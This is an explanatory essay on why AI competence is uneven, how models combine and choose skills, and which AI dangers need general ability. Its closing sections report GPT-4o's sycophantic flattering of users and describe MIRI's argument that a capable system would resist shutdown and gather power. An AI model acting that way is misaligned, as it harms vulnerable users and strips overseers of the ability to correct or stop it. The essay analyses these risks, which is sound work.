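In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) changed what his systems learned, though they were tiny networks playing an invented game. Each round shows a board with numbers in five slots, and the network must predict what kind of board will come next. To do this well, it must add up the numbers in the first slot and classify the total as low, middle or high. It must also keep track of whether the latest total outside the middle range was low or high, because that sets the odds for the next board.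 The totals of the other four slots are irrelevant.

Training a network only to predict the next board also taught it something about addition. Before training, a simple classifier could work out the first slot's total from the network's internal state for 26–37% of boards. Afterwards it could do so for 97–98%. For the other slots, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a version of the game where any slot might matter, all five totals became easy to read. The benefit seems to have reached only the parts of addition that the prediction task used. (A readable total doesn't prove that the network computes it exactly.)

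Learning to predict could also damage a network's ability to add. Tsiokos took a network that could add all 1,555 possible sequences of numbers in a slot and trained it further on prediction alone. After a single training step, it got only 393, 5 and 518 right in three runs. Smaller steps did less harm. When he kept the prediction training from changing the part of the network that adds, it still got all 1,555 right. In a related experiment, training on both tasks together preserved nearly all of the network's ability to add.

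These networks have about 40,000 adjustable numbers each and play one game, so the results are weak evidence of how much transfer happens in a large language model. Developers train large models on many kinds of text together, which is more like the case where the networks kept their ability to add. The experiment shows that two skills can fail to improve together even when one is needed for the other.

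### Jagged profiles

A system has a jagged profile when it is very good at some tasks and fails at others that look similar or easier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence". In a 2023 field experiment, AI greatly improved management consultants' results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that seemed similar.

Uneven skills and a general factor of ability can coexist. Mathur and colleagues compared 30 versions of 19 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on general and scientific creativity. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.76), but about 42% of the variation in one was unexplained by the other. OpenAI's models improved a lot on general questions and then levelled off on scientific ones, while Anthropic's did relatively better on science. Individual models were also uneven, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing well on condensed matter physics but worse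 on nanoscience.

Stronger models also varied more from question to question, producing very few ideas for some and very many for others. This is weaker evidence of growing unevenness than it seems, because the test has no maximum score, and a model that averages 35 ideas can vary much more than one that averages three.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a mathematical account of why failures would persist as models improve. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between, and the true answer wanders at random from one task to the next. For a task at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

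σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

If the known points are at 0 and 4, the error is zero at both, 0.75 a quarter of the way across and 1 in the middle. Errors are therefore largest in the middle of wide gaps, and a user who can't see the gaps has no warning of these errors.

Users also meet wide gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the tasks to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average gap beneath someone crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and halves the expected error, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the bridge. Similarly, more training can make a model better on average while leaving it just as uneven in relative terms.

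The model contains no data about real systems, and it assumes that new knowledge falls at random. A developer who knew where the wide gaps were could fill them first and make the profile smoother. The model also assumes that the system makes the best possible estimate from what it knows, so even a perfect reasoner would be jagged under these conditions. A surprising failure may therefore come from missing knowledge, and doesn't by itself show that a system can't reason.

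Tsiokos's experiments suggest that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. His networks' average errors were more than thirty times smaller than his pass mark allowed. Yet on sequences of boards that he had built as a test, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25, roughly what a network would get by using the wrong odds. Most misread boards had first-slot totals close to a boundary between low, middle and high. In one set of runs, 57 of 58, 289 of 328 and 87 of 87 misreadings fell in the narrow bands around these boundaries.

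Other errors occurred even though the network had the relevant skill. Tsiokos trained some networks both to report the totals and to predict the next board, but without feeding the reported totals into the prediction. In three runs, the network reported totals that put the first slot in the right category but still predicted the next board as if the current board were a different kind, on 326, 617 and 770 boards. When he later connected the two parts and kept the training data the same, misreadings fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. None of the connected networks passed all of his tests, and some failures remained even when he supplied perfect totals, for reasons he could not identify.

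## Whether current systems can combine skills and choose among them

Tsiokos's networks showed that a system can have a skill without using it. Between October 2025 and September 2026, several research groups tested whether language models can combine their skills and choose among them. Most experiments on combining skills used small models, while those on choosing also included leading models.

### Combining skills shown in a prompt

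In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) invented symbols for simple operations on words. An asterisk before two words means replacing each with its opposite, so "dry lie" becomes "wet stand". A hash sign after them means swapping them, so "sad less" becomes "less sad". With both symbols, "rich humble" should become "proud poor". The models already knew about opposites but not about the symbols, so they had to learn from examples in the prompt what each symbol meant and what to do when both appeared.

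The researchers tried nine combined tasks on 12 models that anyone can download. More examples of a combined task improved results, as expected, but more examples of the single operations usually worsened them. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. Models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it.

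The models seem to have relied heavily on the symbols to decide which examples to copy. When the researchers changed the symbols in the combined task to unrelated ones, extra examples of the single operations made little difference. Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help. The researchers got better results by presenting each single operation as a combined task with one step missing, which showed the models where in the sequence the operation belonged.

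This resembles the phone with three apps, since the models could do each operation but had to be shown how to combine them. However, nine of the 12 models date from 2023, and learning two operations and their combination from one prompt is harder than combining skills a model already has.

### Combining skills learned in training

Developers usually refine a language model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Three studies examined what a model must practise at each stage before it can combine skills.

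In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on facts about thousands of invented people. The model memorised some facts during training and could find others only in a text supplied with the question. For example, to name the occupation of the new chief editor's business partner, it might have to read who the editor was, then recall who the partner was and what the partner did.

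One version of the model learned from worked answers to these mixed questions. It got 90% right when its training had included the same chain of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", for other people. It got 76% right when the chain was new but each relation was familiar, and 18% when the chain included a relation that no training question had used. This version had mostly learned particular chains. A second version was trained to recall facts and to read them from a text, but never to do both in one question. It scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same three tests, so it could seldom combine the two skills.

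Reinforcement learning on mixed questions then greatly improved the second version, which ended up well ahead on unfamiliar relations, but barely improved the first. None of the models that started with only one of the two skills did well on all three tests. In this experiment, reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had but could not make up for a missing one.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 functions that each change a string of characters, and ten ways of passing results between them. A task might apply two functions to the original string and feed both results into a third. Starting from one fine-tuned model, the researchers ran equal amounts of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-step combinations. They then tested the model on four-step combinations it had not met:

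| Training | Accuracy on new four-step combinations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on three-step combinations | 42.6% |

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues left eight of the functions out of the reinforcement learning stage, then restored them in different ways. Training on these functions alone did little for longer tasks, but training on them within combinations recovered much of the lost accuracy. They got a similar result when they left out and restored one of the ways of passing results between functions, the part of the task closest to integration.

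Cheng and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning on separate skills first, whereas Kong and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning on combinations, even when the test was a single function. The results probably differ because the studies divided skills differently. In Cheng's study, even a question that used only memory required linking two to five facts, so the model had practised connecting steps before it saw a mixed question. Each of Kong's single functions was one step. Both studies are consistent with the view that a model must practise connecting steps at some point, and results in both were best when reinforcement learning used combined tasks.

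In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what makes combining skills hard. Their tasks involve data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. A single task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3 when positions are counted from 0. A compound task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on short single tasks and another on short compound tasks, then tested both on longer problems.

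Practice on single tasks helped slightly when the compound task repeated one operation. It helped little or not at all when the task mixed insertions and deletions, and two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. The hardest tasks split the work into branches and later merged the results. After practice on single tasks, Qwen3-4B was nearly perfect at the separate steps, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The copy that had practised compound tasks did much better on them and about as well on single tasks, but it also got much worse as the hardest problems grew longer.

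Accumulated small errors can't easily explain a score near zero. If each step worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, 60 steps in a row would still succeed about 55% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the model also fails because a compound task makes it work from half-finished results unlike the starting points it has practised on.

These three models have only four to eight billion parameters, and the researchers excluded models that had already been heavily trained in reasoning. Leading agents have had much of that training, so the low scores are a poor guide to how well those agents combine skills. However, a small trial on practical tool-use tasks showed preliminary signs of the same pattern. "Masters single skills but cannot combine them" may describe a system's training more than its type, because how well the same small network fits that description depends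 heavily on the kind of practice it has had.

### How well leading models combine skills

In tests of leading agents, the skills are often written documents. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that strong models rarely complete without the right document. They tested each model with no skills, with only the right skills, and with the right skills plus five distractors. Two of the distractors were unrelated to the task, and three resembled the right skills but did not apply.

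They also scored how the agents worked. The selection score rises when an agent chooses the right skills and falls when it chooses others. The order score measures how often an agent finished one required step before the next and passed on its result, which is integration under the working definition.

| Model | Tasks solved with no skills | With the right skills | With distractors added | Selection score with distractors | Order score with distractors |
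|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18% | 88% | 80% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 80% | 76% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 72% | 70% | 78.0% | 89.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% | 66% | 54% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10% | 32% | 26% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2% | 18% | 14% | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 8% | 8% | 44.0% | 41.4% |

The three leading models connected steps correctly about 90% of the time, and the two small ones less than half the time. This gap is a good reason not to treat the small-model experiments as evidence about frontier agents. But the skill documents set out much of the workflow, so a high order score is better evidence that an agent can follow and connect instructions than that it can plan without them. The sample is also small, and GPT-5.5's fall from 80% to 76% probably amounts to two tasks out of 50.

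### Choosing from a growing library

If a library has only a few skills, a system can choose well without much judgement. Li tested how accuracy changes as the library grows, using between 5 and 200 invented skills in areas such as mathematics, writing and translation. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Leaving aside a term for similar skills, Li fits the results with

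accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was about 92. The formula gives roughly 70% accuracy with 50 skills, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li calls this a phase transition, comparing it to the limits of human working memory, but those figures describe a fairly gradual decline.

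Similarity between skills mattered more than the size of the library. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Li then added similar skills, such as "compute the mean of all values" beside "add all numbers together". Adding one similar skill for each original cut accuracy by 7–30%, and adding two cut it by 17–63%. A library that grows by drawing on the same few subjects gains more of these near-duplicates. Li's initial results suggest that choosing a category first and then a skill within it reduces the problem.

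GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models cope with far larger libraries. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues let models search a library and read its documents before choosing. They scored each choice as

score = 2 × right skills chosen / (skills chosen + skills needed)

If a task needs two skills and the model picks one of them plus a distractor, it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The researchers recorded how many distractors it took for a model's average score to fall by at least 0.1 and not recover. It took about 26 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 194 for Opus 4.7.

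Complete failure, where a model chose none of the right skills, came only with much larger libraries. With 50,000 distractors, Opus 4.7 still chose at least one right skill 60% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 40% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had dropped to 20% by about 35,000 distractors. The rates given for these very large libraries are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on few tasks. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than an exact figure such as 194.

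Similarity mattered here too. With 50 distractors, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when they were random and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right skills. Opus 4.7 fell from 0.87 to 0.71. Five slightly different company procedures for writing an expenses report could therefore confuse an agent more than fifty unrelated procedures.

### Skills that agents never call

Li's models had to name a skill, so their only possible mistake was naming the wrong one. An agent doing a task can also fail to use any skill, and *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this mistake was far more common. The study gave eight models 177 tasks based on 79 real skill documents. The agent at first saw only each skill's name and a short description, and had to open the document to learn the procedure. With libraries of ten or more skills, agents opened a wrong skill in no more than a few percent of runs. In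 nearly all the other cases where they failed to choose the right skill, they opened none.

The researchers ran every model in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 opened the right skill on 94–97% of tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 did so on only about a third. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill on 32% of tasks in Claude Code but 71% in Codex. How well a system chooses therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model, much as the phone's ability to choose depended on its router.

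Opening a skill was only the start. Even after opening the right document, no model satisfied more than about 64% of the requirements it set out, weighted by importance. Han and colleagues combine the stages into one score:

score = T × (0.7 × C + 0.3 × B)

T is 1 if the agent opened the right skill and 0 otherwise. C is the weighted share of required actions it carried out, and B is the weighted share of prohibitions it respected. An agent that opened the right skill, did 60% of what it required and respected 70% of its prohibitions would score 0.63. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 0.613.

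That figure understates what the agents could do, because it doesn't measure whether they finished the job. The researchers chose tasks whose document contained requirements that a strong model would not otherwise follow, so an agent that solved the problem well in its own way could still score zero. Han and colleagues separately checked whether agents finished the job, and found that using a skill helped when the agent scored above about 0.5. Below that, agents did worse than with no skills, apparently because they committed to a procedure and then didn't carry it through.

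Not using a skill is also often the right choice. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs with and without access to skills. Access improved the result in about 14% of pairs, made no clear difference in 78% and made it worse in 8%. Choosing well therefore includes deciding whether a relevant skill is worth using at that moment, and a test that always requires a skill cannot measure this ability.

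Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a subject with a skill but did not need it. The models that scored highest for using skills tended to be worse at leaving them unused when they weren't needed. On the tasks where the models differed, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made most of the unnecessary calls. Some of their success at opening the right skill may come from a tendency to open any skill that looks related. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that most models usually chose no skill when none applied, though the models in that study only had to name skills, not do the tasks.

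Training can improve this judgement. Chen and colleagues had a model continue from selected points in a task, once with a skill and once without, then trained it to prefer the continuation that succeeded, or the shorter one if both did. On simulated household tasks, giving Qwen3-8B skills without this training lowered its success rate by about 3 percentage points. After the training, its success rate was 7.8 points higher than with no skills, and its average number of skill calls per task fell from 2.55 to 0.44. On a test of using software functions, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.2% while it called skills more often. These are small models with skill libraries built for the tests, but the second result shows that the training did more than reduce skill use.

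### What frontier agents did in 2026

Longer projects are a harder test because nobody can supply a document for every problem that comes up. In 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Such a port involves reading the old code, writing an equivalent, finding out why it fails and correcting it. Each task uses the results of another, and the right next step depends on which error has just appeared, so an agent could not do the work without combining skills and choosing between them.

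Porting also suits agents unusually well. The goal is fixed from the start, and an agent can check the new program against the old one, since the two should behave the same way. The earlier five-step example showed how much a system gains when it can detect a failure and try again. An agent has no such check when it writes a program that people will want to use. The port is also a single success, so it can show that agents are capable of this kind of work but not how often they would fail at similar projects.

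OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced in September that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

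Since that figure covers only successful tasks, "success" often included some human help. How much this counts against the agents depends on the kind of help. A new employee who asks which of two datasets her manager prefers needs help because only the manager knows the answer. One who has spent the afternoon analysing the wrong dataset also needs help, but because she chose badly.

### The evidence at each level of choice

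The evidence is quite different at each of the three levels of choice.

| Level of choice | Evidence that leading systems can do it | Evidence of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a skill | GPT-5.5 and the two Opus models opened the right one on 84–97% of tasks, depending on the harness | Similar skills confuse them, and they open some that they don't need |
| Choosing the next step | Order scores of about 90%, and the Bun port | People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks |
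| Choosing a goal | None of these experiments tested it | People supplied the task every time |

Leading systems can now choose among skills at the first level, but they make more mistakes as their skill libraries grow and skills overlap. People also find choosing harder under these conditions.

At the second level, current systems have done well, but with more human help. Zhu's tasks came with instructions, and an engineer watched the agents on the Bun project. The OpenAI figure is the most direct evidence of how often agents still need such help, although it comes from the company's tests of its own agents.

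The third level is mostly unexplored. Deciding whether to port a program at all means weighing the benefits against everything else the engineers could do with their time. These experiments leave that decision out, perhaps because researchers can score a port by running it but have no comparable way to score a choice of project.

### Are such systems already general?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call language models AGI partly because the models can discuss a wide range of subjects. According to List, they also point out that these models work in many languages, handle images, sound and video as well as text, can connect to robots, and have advanced learning abilities. Agents have since taken on long software projects. Supporters of this view can also point out that models combine skills in ways nobody showed them. Even Kong's model solved 42.6% of new combinations that were longer than any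 it had practised.

They can also draw on List's account of free will to argue that taking a goal from someone else does not make a system weak. On his view, an agent chooses freely if it acts in a goal-directed way, has real alternatives and controls what it does. He rejects the further requirement that the agent control everything that shaped its preferences, since no person could do that. By the same reasoning, an agent whose goal comes from its user might still make real choices about how to reach it.

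Anyone who accepts this verdict has to explain why GLM-5.1 opens the right skill twice as often in one harness as in another, and why leading models carry out under two-thirds of the requirements in a document they have just read. They could answer that people also skip steps in manuals and forget procedures they have been taught. That comparison is fair, but testing it would require giving people the same documents and tasks. The intervention figure is harder to answer, because a person who needed someone to intervene in half of her successful assignments would not yet be a competent researcher.

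The opposite view is that these systems are still weak because people do the parts that matter most. In the agent experiments, people set the task and provided the skills, and at OpenAI they often stepped in before an agent succeeded. Their role is much like that of the phone's owner, except that they step in every few hours instead of after every app. On this view, a success rate that includes their help measures what people and the agent achieve together rather than the agent's own ability.

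Defenders of this verdict have to explain the Bun port, in which one person could not have made every choice for the agents without doing most of the work herself. They also have to explain why extra training turns a small model that can barely combine its skills into one that often can. Both findings count against the word "cannot" in the working definition. "Cannot yet do it reliably without supervision" fits better, but defenders must then decide how much supervision is too much, since human programmers also have colleagues who review their code.

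List also mentions a third view: the philosopher Luciano Floridi suggested in 2023 that AI systems have a new kind of agency without human-like intelligence. Someone with this view could accept that agents combine and choose skills well but deny that they are intelligent in the way people are. Like Searle's, this view distinguishes what an agent does from what kind of mind it has, but it does not address how much human help the agent needs.

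The first two verdicts imply different reasons for that help. If agents are already general, people should mostly still be stepping in to specify what they want, such as which dataset they prefer or how polished a result has to be. If agents are still weak, people should mostly be correcting bad plans, pointing out skills an agent has overlooked and joining up work it has left in pieces. Developers could test this by recording the reason for each intervention as well as how many tasks needed one.

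## Which dangers require general ability

AI agents that depend on people to set their tasks and correct their plans could still do harm, because people miss things and some intend harm. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much danger remains when a system lacks general ability.

On one view, the gravest danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems that act against their interests. People would resist in unforeseen ways, so a system would have to plan across many domains to overcome them. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects human extinction if developers use anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. It calls lower levels of capability "passively safe". If that is right, an analysis of weak AI can leave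 out loss of control.

The opposing position is that narrow ability is enough for a catastrophe. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control requires AGI, but argues that damaging cyberattacks don't, and that an expert who wanted to develop a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, worries instead that people may trust limited machines with jobs the machines are too dumb to do.

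The two positions agree about loss of control but disagree about how much danger remains without it. The remaining danger depends on how much ability each hazard requires from the AI and how much of that ability people can supply themselves.

### What people add to a weak system

The phone with three apps could get someone across town only with its owner's help. A person who wants to do harm can use a specialised tool in the same way. She sets the goal, works out the steps, uses the tool for the step she can't do herself and combines the results. An organisation can divide this work among its staff, and Drexler's coordinating services would have software do much of it. In each case, the whole arrangement has integration and choice even though the tool lacks them.

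How much the tool adds depends on who is using it. Suppose a project has five stages and fails if any of them fails. An expert succeeds 90% of the time at four stages but only 10% of the time at the fifth, which is outside her field. Her chance of finishing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. A tool that raises her success rate at the fifth stage to 90% increases her chance of finishing to 59%.

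A novice with a 50% chance of success at each of five stages finishes about 3% of the time. If a tool made one stage certain, he would finish only 6% of the time. An assistant that raised his chance at every stage to 70% would take him to 17%. These figures are invented and assume that the stages are independent, but they show why a narrow tool matters most to someone who can already do nearly everything else, and why novices need broader help.

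The table shows the minimum the AI itself would need, beyond a single skill, to pose each of five hazards if people supplied everything they could.

| Hazard | Integration | Choice of next step | Its own goals | What people can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a trusted tool | No | No | No | Authority to act on its answers |
| Misuse of a specialised tool | No | No | No | The goal, the plan and the other stages |
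| Many simple systems interacting | No | No | No | The market or network that connects them |
| Mass persuasion | No | No, unless it runs the campaign | No | The message and the audience |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Only a goal that it keeps pursuing when people object | The original task, computers and access |

### Error in a trusted tool

A tool with one skill can do harm when it gives a wrong answer and people act on it. Bundy's example is a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it cannot diagnose. He thinks people trust such systems too much because they take great skill at one thing, such as Go, as a sign of ability at others.

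The mistakes can also be hard to foresee. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities". Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* quotes the project's leader saying he didn't know why Watson got some questions right and others wrong. The mistake was harmless in a quiz, but a hospital that can't predict a tool's mistakes will struggle to decide which of the tool's answers to check.

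The harm a tool can do depends mostly on how much authority people give it. Bundy thinks that errors of this kind usually threaten individuals rather than humanity, but he makes an exception for machines that control weapons of mass destruction. In 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which would have used lasers to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. The system would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to check that an attack was real. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war its supporters hoped to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off missile warning systems, but people had been able to stop any retaliation.

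Even a very reliable detector becomes dangerous if it has this much authority for long enough. If a warning system has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 years is 1 − 0.9999^10,957, or about 67%. If a person reviews every alarm from the same detector and catches 99% of the false ones, the chance of a mistaken response over that period falls to about 1%.

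More general ability could reduce this hazard. Bundy wants AI systems to recognise when a task is outside their competence and ask a person for help, which is a form of choice. He also says that worrying about machines that are too smart distracts us from the threat of machines that are too dumb. But the danger of unreliable machines is not evidence that highly capable ones would be safe. Bundy wrote before general-purpose chatbots existed, and he expected future AI to be a collection of machines, each brilliant in one narrow area and useless elsewhere.

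### Misuse of a specialised tool

Computer programs caused serious disruption long before any had general abilities. In 1988, Gizmodo recounts, a program that the student Robert Morris wrote to measure the size of the internet spread to thousands of computers and disrupted them for days. Morris didn't intend the damage. In a deliberate attack, the United States used Stuxnet to get into the software that controlled Iranian nuclear centrifuges. People chose the purpose of both programs and decided when to release them.

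These cases show that a harmful program needs very little ability of its own, but they don't show how much AI would add. Researchers who study biological risks call this addition "uplift" and have tried to measure it by comparing people who have AI models with people who have only the internet.

The performance of OpenAI's o3 model gave reason to expect a large effect. In early 2025, it outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

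*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stood in for a complex procedure in virology. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

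The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this gap fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI tended to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

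So few people finished that the main result is weaker evidence against a small or medium effect than against an enormous one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. When they later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have been a slight hindrance or more than doubled the success rate.

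The trial also tested old models. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last few weeks. These models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for one of the tasks, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. Participants may also have been less practised at using AI than future users will be, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial can't show that the models of late 2026 would give a novice little help.

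The trial also tested only part of what a real project would require. The researchers provided the laboratory and supplies, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. The result therefore concerns help with single stages more than help with combining them. Small gains at each stage could multiply, but the pooled analysis gave a gain of only about 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, with similar uncertainty.

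AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The study had only 57 participants, who knew whether they had AI, but the uncertainty range of 2.63 to 6.87 excludes a small effect.

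Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. A person can supply the integration and choice that a tool lacks, but may do so badly. In Hong's study, participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. A novice's limits therefore give some protection against misuse, which software could remove by taking over the novice's part of the work.

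GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some computer-based biological design workflows on their own. People without training can then use specialised tools that once required it. Agents also let experts test far more designs. An expert can still misuse an AI that has only one strong skill, but misuse by novices becomes more likely as AI gets better at combining skills and choosing steps.

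### Many simple systems interacting

Systems can also cause harm together when each does what its owner wants. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 1,000 points, or about 9%. According to Gizmodo, most of this "flash crash" took about five minutes, and it briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value. The index regained about 600 points within 20 minutes.

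Many of the traders that day were computer programs that could buy and sell within milliseconds. American regulators concluded that these programs made the fall worse by selling aggressively and then withdrawing from the market. A later independent study concluded that technology played an important part but wasn't the whole explanation. The crash is therefore good evidence that simple programs can amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they can create one.

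To see how the amplification works, suppose ten programs each own shares priced at 100, and each has a single rule, which is to sell if the price drops below a set level. The levels are 99.5, 98.5, 97.5 and so on down to 90.5, and every sale lowers the price by 1. Someone who needs cash sells a few shares, and the price drops to 99. That triggers the first program, whose sale takes the price to 98 and triggers the next. After all ten have sold, the price is 89, and only one point of the 11-point fall came directly from the original sale.

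No program in this market combines skills, chooses among them or has a goal beyond its rule. But the price connects the programs, so each one's output becomes the next one's input. This is a kind of composition, though nobody designed it and it serves no task. Making each program cleverer might not help, since selling before everyone else can be a sensible choice for its owner, but changing the market might. If each program's sale lowered the price by only half a point, the first sale would take it from 99 to 98.5 and the chain would stop. A pause in trading would also give people time to look for a reason to buy.

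Someone who examined the ten programs one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The same could be true of other connected systems. Gizmodo suggests that automated systems might someday disrupt power grids or factories faster than people could react, but it gives no example of this happening, and it expected the conditions for a real catastrophe to arise by the 2040s. The flash crash shows that simple systems can cause sudden, expensive disruption. It doesn't show that they can cause lasting damage to a whole society, because the market recovered most of its loss within half an hour.

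### Mass persuasion

A narrow system could become good at persuasion because developers can collect a lot of evidence about what works. Millions of people respond to messages every day, often within minutes, and human psychology changes slowly enough for old data to remain useful. A program that ranks posts by how long people look at them has only one skill, but it can affect what a large part of a country reads. The company that runs it supplies the audience and decides what to measure.

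Transformer points to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The article suggests that its powers of emotional manipulation and persuasion may have played a significant part in several suicides. That would be a grave harm from a system well short of AGI. But GPT-4o was a general-purpose system, so the case doesn't show that a narrow one could cause such harm. Agreeing with a vulnerable person is also different from changing the minds of people who disagree, which a political campaign has to do.

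Someone running a persuasion campaign has to write messages, choose which groups to address, answer opponents and change the plan when the news changes, and may not learn for months whether any of it worked. A political party or a government can use AI for the writing and do the rest itself. Mass persuasion therefore doesn't require integration or choice from the AI, although a system that ran the whole campaign would need both.

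The damage such a campaign could do is less certain. The other side could also use cheaper messages, and people may become more suspicious as they learn how easy the messages are to produce. Propaganda can matter in a close election without persuading most people, but the GPT-4o case provides no estimate of an effect on that scale.

### Loss of control

A chess engine already has one ingredient of loss of control, because it pursues a goal persistently. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, which finds another plan if an opponent blocks its first. But Stockfish can deal only with obstacles on the board, so it can't stop someone from unplugging the computer.

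MIRI argues that a system needs much broader abilities to finish long projects in the real world, where surprises keep upsetting its plans. It has to foresee many kinds of obstacle and find ways round them. But people who try to switch the system off or change its goal are obstacles too. Money, computers and influence would help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to resist people and gather power, even without human emotions or a wish to survive for its own sake.

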